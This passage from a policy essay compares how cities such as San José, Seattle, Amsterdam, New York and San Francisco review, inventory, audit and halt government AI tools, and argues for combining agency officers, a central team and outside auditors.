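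San José also bans some uses, including fully automated decisions made without meaningful human oversight that substantially affect a person's rights or safety. The central office therefore has to ask how autonomous a tool is before deciding whether to approve it. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* describes technologies that the office's reviewers rejected because they conflicted with the city's privacy policy.

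San José's published reviews are better than anything on New York's list. One covers Google software that translates residents' messages to the 311 helpline. The city's *AI Reviews & Inventory* reports the software's BLEU scores, which measure how closely a machine's translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The software scored 74 from English to Vietnamese but only 34 from Vietnamese to English. The reviewers approved it and told the city to improve the weaker direction. They also recorded that it runs automatically and that people occasionally check its work afterwards.

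But the tool belongs to the Information Technology Department, whose director is the CIO, and the CIO appoints the privacy officer. San José's reviewers were judging their own department's product, much as OTI did. They were at least open about it, and residents who disagree with the approval can see the scores behind it.

The inventory is a working list that the privacy office adds to as it finishes reviews, so it covers only what the office has reviewed. The city began it in January 2023, so it could be missing an older system that never came up for review, or a feature that arrived in a software update.

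#### Seattle, Amsterdam and Helsinki

Seattle's 2023 policy on generative AI requires employees to get the IT department's approval even for free software, which addresses a gap that New York leaves open. However, the requirement works only to the extent that employees are willing to ask for approval.

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their AI systems in 2020, each with a handful of entries. The registers explain the tools to residents, but the cities' ordinary management still decides whether and how to use them. A good entry can still be informative. Amsterdam's entry on Smart Check, its abandoned welfare model, showed who made each decision.

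### When the central guidance is weak

New York State already had a central technology office and an acceptable-use policy for AI when the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited it in 2025. His auditors found the central guidance inadequate, as they had in New York City two years earlier. The state's patchy first inventory gives little reason to think agencies had filled the gap themselves.

This complicates the case for both sides. Supporters of central control can say that the state's office had too little power. Opponents can reply that the office did not use the power it had to write clear instructions, and that more power would not have helped. An agency told to use AI responsibly, but not how to test a model or how many errors are too many, has to invent its own standard whether or not the instruction is binding.

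### Who should be able to stop a tool

Suppose a software update causes a benefits agency's model to misread payslips from one large employer, and the agency starts denying benefits to that company's workers. The response would differ under each of the main alternatives.

A responsible officer inside the agency would probably hear about a problem with a model first, from caseworkers or angry applicants, and would know which rule the model was breaking. But the officer works for the commissioner who chose the model, and may not want to shut it down. Small agencies would also struggle to find anyone suitable for the role. Most of the bodies in New York's latest reporting listed no tools, so in many of them the role would be a minor duty for someone with another job.

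A central office with the power to halt tools could act against the commissioner's wishes. It would first have to learn of the problem, and a halt could make things worse. If the office switched the model off with nobody ready to process applications by hand, people whose payslips the model had read correctly would go unpaid too. San José's rule on gradual withdrawal is a sensible way to prevent that. A halt could also expire after two weeks unless the mayor confirmed it in writing, so the office could act fast but the mayor would make the final decision.

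An independent auditor doesn't have to defend a product or please a commissioner. The MyCity audit showed OTI's accuracy figures to people who could question them, which OTI's weekly reports had not done. But the auditors spent six months asking for planning documents that OTI never adequately provided, and they could not make OTI accept any of their recommendations.

Audits are also slow, and the workers in the example would have missed their rent long before one was published. The City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026), by the Texas city's internal auditors, covers October 2023 to March 2025 and came out in February 2026, almost 11 months after that period ended.

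Politicians can also weaken an audit without abolishing it. Mission Local (2026) reported that in July 2026 San Francisco's supervisors voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance that, among other changes, cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from every year to every five years. The city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford lab to find redundant provisions using AI. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who voted against the ordinance, used Anthropic's Claude to work out what it changed.

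There was a reasonable case for reforming the yearly audit. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (City and County of San Francisco, 2025), a report by the Controller's own auditors, had recommended changing the law so that the city could match oversight to risk. A low-risk device might then need a check every five years and a police drone one every year. Moving the whole audit to a five-year cycle instead reduces the work on both, regardless of risk.

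The best arrangement probably combines agency officers, a small central team and an outside auditor. Each agency would name an officer who answers for its tools. The central team would have the power to halt risky tools and would not report to anyone who builds or buys AI. The auditor, from outside the executive branch, would test individual cases, including those handled by the central office's own tools. In New York, the City Comptroller could do most of this auditing, though someone else, such as the state comptroller, would have to examine the Comptroller's own automatic translations.

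Three layers of oversight could easily produce the duplicate reviews that San Francisco complains about, so only tools that can affect someone's income, home, family or liberty should go through all three. A captioning program needs only an entry on a list and a person to contact when it fails. The chatbot would have been harder to classify, because it made no decisions and OTI could fairly have called it an information service. It should still have gone to the central team, because a landlord who believed its answer could have turned away a family with a housing voucher.
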